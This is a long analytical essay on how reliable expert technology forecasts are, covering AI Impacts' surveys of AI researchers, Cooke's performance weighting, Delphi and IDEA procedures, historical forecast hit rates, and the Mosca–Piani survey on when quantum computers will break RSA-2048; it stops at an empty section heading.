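AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers much the same questions four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents to each survey. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results did not come out until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, 2,052 of 19,874 invited researchers replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the organisers drew their list.

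The table gives the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% probability, for two descriptions of AI that outperforms people at everything.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

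Each date combines answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions, which the organisers assigned at random. In 2023, the 50% date for every task was 34 years away with fixed-year questions and 17 years away with fixed-probability questions. Grace and colleagues found that fixed-year questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Because the assignment was random, the difference must come from the questions and not the respondents. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts dates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition, slightly less than the 17-year gap in 2023.

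The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is smaller than the 17-year difference due to format, but format doesn't explain it, because both surveys used the same mixture of formats. The change was also statistically significant among people who answered the fixed-probability version, and even the later of the two 2023 dates, 34 years away, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Measuring that change depends on keeping the wording the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that another team repeated the 2016 survey in 2019 but reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which makes comparison difficult.

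### Every task, but not every job?

The larger gap is between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. The probability that all occupations can be automated by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability that machines are better at every task by then. In all four surveys, however, respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come decades later.

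The 2023 survey received 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the organisers gave most questions only to random subsets of respondents. The comparison is therefore between groups and doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. But if random samples of the same profession give incompatible answers, at least one of the two forecast dates is a poor guide to what its members would believe after careful thought.

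The gap could reflect differences between the two questions, and Grace and colleagues point to two. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. This can explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Suppose, for illustration, that a respondent puts the chance of automating every task by 2047 at 50% if there is no disruption, and the chance of automating every occupation by then at 20%. To reconcile the two, the respondent would need to expect a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent automation.

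The other difference is the order of the questions. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents had to estimate this for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. That exercise brings hard cases to mind. People who were asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have been thinking of typical tasks. If so, the later date might be more carefully considered, although thinking about a hard case can also lead people to overestimate how long it will take to automate.

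Some respondents may also have answered a question about when employers would really replace people, even though the definition told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption". This is an easy misreading, even for professional reviewers. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording excludes.

The late dates also depend partly on curve fitting. The organisers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. People given fixed years were usually asked about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A date of 2116 is 93 years after the 2023 survey, so for this half of the sample it relies on the shape of the fitted curve well beyond the last year they were asked about.

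Grace and colleagues also estimated a date by asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they had worked in it, then extending that pace. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for all occupations. This calculation assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

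Wording matters less for some other questions. In 2023, three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced medians of 5% or 10%. But Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, since they know the subject and are more used to numbers.

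### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also include dozens of narrower tasks, and the predicted dates for some have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024 and to write a good high-school history essay by 2026. Language models could do both by those dates. OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model earned the top grade in 2023 on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

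AI improved at mathematics much faster than the researchers had expected. In 2016, they thought it would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for undergraduates. Nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers were too optimistic about robots, which they expected to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years. Respondents in 2023 still expected this to happen in the future.

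These are selected cases, so they do not give a hit rate. A fair count would be hard because the surveys define a task as "feasible" when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Nobody can check that when no laboratory has tried. Even after a serious attempt, people can disagree about whether a milestone was met. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of human StarCraft players in 2019, about three years ahead of the forecast, but the milestone required a system that played from video of the screen, and AlphaStar received the game's data in another form.

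Exponential growth bias would make forecast dates consistently too late, but the forecasts don't show that pattern. For 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, later respondents gave later dates than the original respondents, while the date for machines that are better than humans at every task moved earlier. The same researcher can give a date that is too early for laundry and one that is too late for mathematics. Averaging over thousands of researchers does not remove an error that most of them share.

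### Cooke's classical model

The AI Impacts surveys give every respondent equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought that experts should instead be weighted by how well they answer seed questions. He developed this method, called the classical model, at Delft University of Technology and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

For each seed, the expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The organisers then count how many true values fell in each interval and compute a calibration score:

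calibration = 1 − F(2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of seeds, sᵢ is the share of them in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum, which is zero if the observed shares equal the expected ones and grows as they diverge.

Suppose an expert has ten seeds, of which 2, 3, 3 and 2 fall in the four intervals. Each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05), or 0.277, and each inner one contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), or −0.122. The four contributions add up to 0.311, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 6.22. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 6.22 about 10% of the time, so the score is 0.10. This means a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten, although the figure is only approximate because ten seeds are few for this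 formula.

| Seeds in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

By the standards of such studies, an expert whose 90% intervals miss four times in ten is mildly overconfident, and six misses in ten are enough to bring the score close to zero. The score also falls as the number of seed questions grows, so if the same expert answered 20 seeds in the same proportions, it would be 0.006.

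An expert could do well on calibration alone by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than an even spread over that range. The formula is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of the range that interval i occupies. If the range is 0 to 100, an expert whose quantiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose quantiles are 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. (For quantities that vary over orders of magnitude, such as qubit counts, the analyst can use a logarithmic range.)

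An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose Anna has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, while Ben has 0.10 and 1.76, and Carla has 0.002 and 1.76. Their products are about 0.46, 0.18 and 0.003, so Anna gets 72% of the weight, Ben 28% and Carla about half a percent. Precise answers raise Ben's weight but can't make up for Carla's poor calibration, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and information scores usually vary much less.

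The analyst can also give zero weight to experts below a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The final forecast on the questions of interest is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Performance weights are likely to improve scores on the seed questions that the analyst used to set them. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 when they used the same seed questions to set the weights and score the combined forecast. For a fairer test, they set the weights on some of the questions and scored the forecast on the others. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies.

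Earlier results were less favourable. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen removed one seed at a time, used the rest to set the experts' weights, and predicted the missing one. He found no clear advantage for Cooke's method across 14 studies. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his method. Leaving out a seed on which an expert did badly improves that expert's record, so the expert gets extra weight on the question where it does most harm. The objection is valid, and leaving out larger groups of seeds reduces the problem. However, most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators.

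Their strongest evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others comes from *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2021), in which Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi used answers from about 530 experts to 580 seed questions. They shuffled the answers at random within each panel to see how much experts' scores would differ by luck alone. The real scores differed far more than the shuffled ones.

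The same paper compares two ways of combining forecasts with a baseline, the plain average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, then taking the median of the result, improved on the baseline by 46%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. An organiser can therefore get most of the gain without scoring the experts, by asking them for ranges instead of single numbers.

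In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so hard to construct a valid measure of an expert's substantive knowledge. Seed questions may instead test how careful an expert is with numbers in general. The scores are also noisy. In the worked example, if the true value for one of the ten seed questions had fallen in the lower half of the expert's range instead of below it, the calibration score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31, and the expert's weight relative to everyone else's would have tripled.

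Still, even a rough test can identify people whose 90% ranges miss most of the time, and such people are common among specialists. For a panel on quantum computing or AI, removing them is probably a better use of seed questions than making fine distinctions among the rest.

### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures are meant to improve the answers themselves. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and often the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. The process can be repeated for several rounds. RAND researchers used the method for long-range technology forecasts in 1964, and Japan's national surveys later did the same.

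Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel went through three rounds in late 2025 and judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Careful procedure doesn't guarantee that these figures are accurate, and nobody can check them against outcomes yet.

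Delphi did fairly well in the scored experiments reviewed in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. Many of the studies tested students on almanac questions, so the results are better evidence about groups in general than about specialists on unfamiliar problems.

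Delphi panels usually end up closer to agreement than they began, but this doesn't necessarily mean that their forecasts have improved. Woudenberg (1991), in *An Evaluation of Delphi*, concluded that the method is extremely efficient at producing consensus but does so through pressure to conform. Feedback can change a panel's median or mean even when nobody has learned anything new about the technology. The members of the invented panel from earlier gave probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 80%. If the organisers show them their mean, 25.6%, and everyone moves halfway towards it, the mean stays the same but the median rises from 5% to 15.3%. If the organisers instead show them the median and everyone moves halfway towards that, the median stays at 5% but the mean falls to 15.3%.

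Revision improves the forecast only if the people furthest from the truth change their estimates the most. That can happen when those who know the subject keep their estimates and the others revise theirs in response to good reasons. It is less likely when the question is about a machine no one has built, because experts have little way of telling who knows best.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the exchange of reasons but doesn't require consensus. Experts first make private estimates, then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, and finally make new private estimates, which the organisers average. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and make sure that everyone is answering the same question.

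To estimate a quantity, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. Letting experts choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this format on epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. After adjustment to a nominal 80% confidence level, the ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in earlier studies.

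In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the whole protocol with 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups. The groups forecast 14 events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. A group's average almost always beat its individual members, and estimates improved after discussion. But every group followed the protocol, so part of the improvement might have come from just making a second estimate.

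The participants also found that discussion cleared up ambiguities in the questions, which may be its most useful contribution to forecasts of capability thresholds. If a dozen AI researchers had to discuss "every task" and "all occupations" in the same session, they would soon notice that their dates for the two conflicted and would have to say what they meant. Thousands of people filling in a questionnaire separately can't clarify their answers this way.

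### What seed questions leave untested

Seed questions for a panel on quantum computing could ask for the lowest two-qubit error rate that any laboratory will report next year, or the number of qubits in the largest new device. Both would resolve quickly, and a panellist who did well on them would probably be good at judging the pace of hardware. But when a machine first breaks RSA-2048 also depends on how much hardware the task turns out to require, and no question that resolves next year can settle that.

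Two experts could give identical answers to every seed question and still disagree tenfold about how many physical qubits it takes to break RSA-2048. If qubit counts double every two years, their forecast dates would be 6.6 years apart. Cooke's method weights experts by their seed answers, so it would give these two equal weight however many seed questions the organisers added.

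## How older technology forecasts turned out

Some old technology forecasts were for dates 20 or 30 years ahead that have now passed. Many were about when a technology that did not yet exist would first appear, which makes them more like a CRQC forecast than any seed question about next year's hardware is.

### The RAND study of 1964

The first published Delphi study was Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, about half worked for RAND or advised it. They divided the participants into six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, and gave each panel four rounds of questions about the next 50 years. For most events they reported a median date, the year by which the middle respondent thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened.

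The median forecast for controlled fusion power was 1986, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000. Forty years after that median date, no fusion power station exists. The automation panel expected that by 1990 a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. No system could take such a test from the printed page, diagrams included, until the language models of the 2020s that accept images, so the panel's date was more than 30 years too early.

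Gordon and Helmer gave the dates for automatic translation only in charts, but they listed events in order of median date, so the neighbouring entries give a range for each panel. The science panel's median date fell between 1971 and 1975. The automation panel's version required correct grammar, and its median date fell between 1974 and 1979. Some organisations used rough machine translation in the 1970s, but reliably grammatical translation took several more decades. The science panel's question didn't specify how good the translation had to be, so whether its forecast was right depends on the standard used.

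Gordon and Helmer added the IQ test to their study because of a similar problem. When they first asked the automation panel a vaguer question about machine intelligence, at least a quarter of the replies were "never". They suspected that the wording was ambiguous, so they substituted the test and later explained that the machine only had to respond to printed questions. The clearer wording helped the panel agree, and the middle half of the answers narrowed to 1984–2000, but those dates were badly wrong.

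These forecasts would still have been wrong with a larger margin for error. Three of the panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened, and it was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. At that ratio, the 90% dates would be about 2004 for fusion and 2011 for the IQ test.

The space panel did much better on the Moon. Its chart puts a crewed landing between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. Gordon and Helmer attributed the members' close agreement about the next 15 years to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. NASA had a deadline and the money to meet it. The same study also included forecasts of a permanent lunar base by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000, but Congress cut NASA's budget once the race to the Moon was over.

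Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel for one date under existing policy and another under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. An expert who judges the engineering perfectly can therefore still get the date wrong by a factor of two by misjudging the budget.

The study has no proper hit rate. In *The Delphi Method* (2016), Gordon lists 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses, which would make the hit rate 72%, but he calls this a cursory review and doesn't compare dates. He counts translation as a success, along with oral contraceptives, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960. His list leaves out some of the science panel's failures, such as profitable mining of the ocean floor, which the panel had expected by about 1990.

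A later writer at RAND was just as generous, and judges this generous can find some truth in almost any forecast. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) responds to the forecast that people would breed intelligent animals for menial labour by noting that armed forces were already training marine mammals in 1964.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has run Delphi surveys on future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The first had 644 topics and 2,482 replies, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 replies. Looking about 30 years ahead, experts gave the year they expected each topic to be realised.

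For the ninth survey, twelve expert panels judged how the first five had turned out. As Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, they found that about 70% of the topics had been realised. That figure includes topics realised only in part, and most of the successes are of this kind. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the position roughly 20 years after each survey:

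| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The hit rate is 64% to 84% if partial successes count in full, 39% to 53% if they count as half, and 10% to 28% if they don't count. Some topics were not yet due after 20 years, so those not counted as hits had not necessarily failed.

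The questions changed between surveys, so the fall from 28% to 10% does not show that experts were getting worse. In the first survey, 24% of the topics had early expected dates, compared with 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also had more questions about whether a technology would be in wide use, and judges tend to call such topics partly realised.

The panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because it was often hard to say when a topic had been realised. These figures therefore count a technology that experts expected in 1980 and that arrived in 2005 as a success. The choice of topics can also affect the success rate. In the first official follow-up, NISTEP, the government institute in charge of the surveys, assessed 530 of the original 644 topics and found 64% at least partly realised. Its sample consisted of topics due before 1991 and apparently some due later that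 had already come true, and including those would raise the rate.

About 30% of the topics remained unrealised no matter how long the judges waited. In 1992, experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008, and neither exists. They also expected by 2007 a treatment that would prevent cancer from spreading. That forecast had moved later in every survey, and the ninth survey put general clinical use at 2032.

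Some forecasts were also far too late. In the sixth survey, whose results came out in 1997, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists in Scotland had already done it and announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which hides the few respondents who see a breakthrough coming. That may be part of the reason, but someone reading the full range of answers in 1996 would not have known which minority to believe.

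### Hit rates and the rules behind them

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technologies they expected by the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts judge the list and published the results in 2002. The experts judged about 80% of the forecasts on computing and communications correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving thought Albright's method sound enough that repeating the work would add little.

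Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 statements about warfare around 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. At least four judges from a group of ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for statements about sensing, computing and communications, and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

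A technology counted as available if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, put one on sale or begun using one, even experimentally. Some of the statements were easy, such as one from 2000 that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Others contradicted each other. One source expected laser weapons on aircraft and another expected none. The average describes a collection of published ideas that nobody in the 1990s could have followed in full.

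Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, treating a statement that something was possible if research went well as a prediction that it would happen. This made the test harder for cautious forecasters. Other choices may have favored the forecasts, since both men held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that they did not count important technologies the forecasters had failed to mention.

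Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues accepted a forecast only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would call the forecast correct, while Fye and colleagues would reject it, because their window runs from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If it arrived in 2025, the verdicts would be reversed.

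Their rule is closer to what someone planning for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer needs to know, since an organisation with ten years to replace its encryption will plan differently from one with 25. Experts seem to be much better at naming technologies that will eventually work than at predicting when they will.

### Quantities that change smoothly

The 1964 study also forecast world population, a quantity with a continuous history. The population panel's median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, which was 16% below the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. But the world had passed 5.1 billion by 1988, 12 years ahead of the forecast. The panel's forecast for 2100 was 8 billion, and the world reached that in 2022.

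Gordon and Helmer plotted a simple extension of past population growth, and the middle half of the panel's answers lay entirely below it. The experts expected growth to slow, chiefly because of birth control, and it did, but later than they thought.

In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Ryan Wiser and colleagues reported a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists. The specialists' median forecast was that the cost of wind power would fall by 24% to 30% between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of installation, and by 35% to 41% by 2050.

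Wiser and a partly different team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 specialists, published as *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). Costs had fallen far faster than the first panel expected. The new panel expected them to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, to about half the level the first panel had forecast for that year. These figures imply that costs fell by roughly 40% in five years, about as much as the first panel had expected over 35 years.

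In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert and statistical model forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, from various past years, with actual costs in 2019. The models extended each technology's own record, for example by assuming that its cost would keep falling by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Overall, the models came somewhat closer to the actual costs than the experts did, but both methods underestimated progress in almost every case.

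The experts also gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. People who are less accurate than a simple model have little reason to be more confident. The comparison could cover only technologies with a cost record up to 2019, so it would have left out any technology that experts expected to become cheap but nobody managed to sell. Experts may therefore have been less cautious about energy in general than the comparison suggests.

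### Are experts too hopeful about arrivals and too cautious about trends?

The failed forecasts for fusion and the lunar base, together with those for wind and population, suggest that experts expect first arrivals too early and underestimate steady change. If this rule held, a planner could correct for it by assuming that every first arrival will come later than forecast and every trend will be steeper.

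Several milestones arrived about when experts forecast, or much earlier. Forecasts were about right for the Moon landing, at least 18 years too late for cloned livestock and about 25 years too late for the Putnam mathematics competition. Doubling every forecast wait would have improved the fusion forecasts but made these three worse.

The trends have exceptions. Building a nuclear power station in the United States became more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, although many in the industry had expected it to become cheaper. Offshore wind costs rose in the early 2020s as interest rates and material prices increased, so even a forecast of steeper cost declines can be too optimistic for a time. Experts may also show little bias over short periods, as with the AI forecasters who were mostly close on benchmark scores a year ahead.

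Forecasts of trends and forecasts of arrivals also overlap, because a trend crosses thresholds as it moves. The forecasts that Wiser and colleagues collected from experts in 2015 imply that wind costs would be 35% below their 2014 level around 2050. Costs fell that far about 30 years earlier. If the survey had asked the experts when costs would reach that level, an answer consistent with their forecasts would have been too pessimistic.

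A better distinction may be whether experts knew what the achievement required. In 1964, engineers could calculate how much thrust a flight to the Moon would need, whereas physicists did not yet know how hard it would be to confine a hot plasma. Albright suggested a related reason why the computing forecasts did so well, which is that the long decline in computing costs was already visible in 1967. The distinction fits the cases, but it was drawn after the fact, and someone in 1964 might have thought that fusion was well understood.

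The surviving records also tend to make experts look too optimistic. Survey organisers ask about things that have not happened yet, so an early success drops out of the next survey while an unsolved problem appears again. A success such as cloned livestock therefore counts only once, but preventing the spread of cancer can count as a failure several times.

A survey may leave out developments that later come as a surprise, and its hit rate will not count those omissions. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the topics of the Japanese surveys for mentions of AI. They found 14 in the 1992 survey, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. The organisers had dropped the subject two years before neural networks transformed image recognition.

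Other forecasts are lost before anyone can check them. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) explains that futurists seldom revisit old work, partly because it belongs to clients and partly because nobody has much incentive to do so. People are more likely to remember and reprint the forecasts that came true, which makes experts as a group look more accurate than they were.

Forecasters don't always judge their past predictions favorably. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. The contributors found their predictions too optimistic, and many had lost faith in the exercise. The biases in these records work in different directions, and nobody has measured their relative size, so the records don't support a standard correction to the date an expert forecasts.

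### When the requirement is uncertain

A missed forecast date doesn't show which part of the reasoning was wrong. Laboratories improved the performance of fusion plasmas by orders of magnitude after 1964, but not enough for a power station. The forecast of a lunar base failed mainly because governments stopped funding the work. Gordon and Helmer's panels gave a year in both cases but did not say what level of performance they thought sufficient. Their forecasts therefore can't show whether experts are better at judging how fast performance will improve or how much is needed.

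Japan's judges came closest to separating the causes because they recorded why each topic had not been realised. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and cost was also frequent in transport and energy. For around 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, the judges pointed to an alternative technology, which often means that people met the same need another way. For example, an international ISDN telephone network was expected in 2004, but other technologies were used instead. However, the "technical difficulty" category includes both fields that advanced more slowly than expected and fields that advanced on schedule but had further to go than expected.

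The records are more useful as a check on how precise a date can be. Suppose a panel's median date for a CRQC is 15 years away. If the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found applied here, the machine would have about a one in seven chance of arriving between 10.5 and 19.5 years from now. The rate comes from a mixture of technologies and may be too low for this one, and it does not show whether the remaining probability lies earlier or later. It is still a reason to distrust a forecast that puts most of the probability within a few years of the median.

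The success of statistical models is harder to apply to quantum computing. A forecaster could extrapolate qubit counts or error rates much as Meng and colleagues extrapolated energy costs, and might well predict those quantities better than an expert panel. But the date for breaking RSA-2048 also depends on how quickly the hardware requirement falls, and the energy forecasts did not involve a changing threshold.

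Fixing the requirement in advance brings a different risk, that a machine may meet it without having the abilities it was meant to indicate. The automation panel had trouble forecasting machine intelligence in general, so Gordon and Helmer asked it to forecast a score on an IQ test instead. In their sketch of the year 2000, they then described "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", as if a machine with that score would have the abilities of a person with the same score. Language models can now answer many IQ test questions and still fail at work that most people find easy, so even a correct date for the score would have left open what else the machine could do.

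## A repeated survey: when quantum computers will break encryption

A single forecast, like the one made in 1964, can't show whether the expected date is getting closer or moving away. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked quantum-computing specialists the same question every year since 2019. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization concerned with risk in financial services, publishes the results.

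Both men work at evolutionQ, which sells products and services for moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Mosca co-founded and runs the company, which gains if clients think the threat is near. The reports disclose this interest. The 2023 and 2024 editions give the number of people who chose each answer, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

The survey is meant to help organisations decide when to replace their encryption. Mosca's rule adds the years that data must stay secret to the years that the replacement will take. If the total is longer than the wait for a CRQC, someone who copies encrypted data today may be able to read it while it still needs to be secret. A bank that needs seven years to change its systems, and must then keep records secret for ten more, is exposed if a CRQC arrives within 17 years. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's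 Most-Secure Communications* (2020) estimates that the worldwide transition will take decades, far longer than the experts consulted expected to have before a CRQC arrives. For a planner in that position, a small chance of an early arrival can matter more than the most likely date.

### The panel and the question

Mosca and Piani try to keep the 2019 respondents and invite others from a list of more than a hundred leading researchers. Some don't reply, and others decline because they lack time or their employer forbids it. The questionnaire takes less than half an hour, and a busy respondent may answer only the main question, sometimes by email. Most of the 32 respondents in 2024 worked at universities, though more of the academics than before also had a role in a company.

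The panel consists of prominent people who agreed to answer, not a random sample of the field. Its members are well informed, but they have chosen to spend their careers on quantum computing, and someone convinced that it will never work would be unlikely to do that. In 2024, 28 of the 32 thought a CRQC was at least 70% likely within 30 years.

The main question, about factoring a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours, has stayed the same throughout, as have the five time periods, which range from 5 to 30 years. Mosca and Piani avoided vaguer phrases such as "useful quantum computers" because one expert might think of machines with a few dozen physical qubits and another of machines with thousands of logical ones.

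For each period, respondents choose one of seven likelihood bins, from "extremely unlikely (<1% chance)" to "extremely likely (>99% chance)". The end bins are each one percentage point wide, and the middle bin is 40 points wide. Mosca and Piani chose a few unequal bins partly because the estimates are so uncertain. They also argue that, when the consequences are grave, a rise from below 1% to between 1% and 5% matters more than one from below 30% to between 30% and 35%. These bins suit a bank deciding whether it can still ignore the risk, but they make the panel's average hard to estimate precisely.

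### From seven bins to one percentage

To calculate an average, Mosca and Piani first give every answer the lowest probability in its bin, then repeat the sum with the highest. They call the results the pessimistic and optimistic interpretations, where the optimist is someone who expects the machine soon. These are the ten-year answers from 2024:

| Answer | Respondents | Lowest value | Highest value | Respondents × lowest | Respondents × highest |
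|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely (<1%) | 4 | 0% | 1% | 0 | 4 |
| Very unlikely (<5%) | 11 | 1% | 5% | 11 | 55 |
| Unlikely (<30%) | 7 | 5% | 30% | 35 | 210 |
| About 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% | 150 | 350 |
| Likely (>70%) | 3 | 70% | 95% | 210 | 285 |
| Very likely (>95%) | 2 | 95% | 99% | 190 | 198 |
| Extremely likely (>99%) | 0 | 99% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | | | 596 | 1,102 |

Dividing the totals by the 32 answers gives chances of 18.6% and 34.4%. These differ only because of the width of the bins, so the range between them isn't a margin of error, and the true chance could easily lie outside it.

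Both averages combine the answers of a large group who think a CRQC very unlikely by then and a small group who think it likely. Fifteen of the 32 respondents put the chance below 5%. The five respondents most confident that one will exist contribute 400 of the 596 points in the lower total, or two-thirds. Mosca and Piani warn that outliers and skewed answers can make averages hard to interpret, and that an average isn't necessarily the best estimate.

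Small differences in the counts also change the result. For the five-year question, the report's summary table has one more person under "unlikely" and one fewer under "very unlikely" than its appendix. The appendix counts give an upper average of 14.3%, which matches the published 14%, while the summary table would give 15.1%. In 2024 Mosca and Piani also invited respondents to give exact percentages, to see how far the bins distort people's views, but only 12 did.

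### The jump in the 2025 edition

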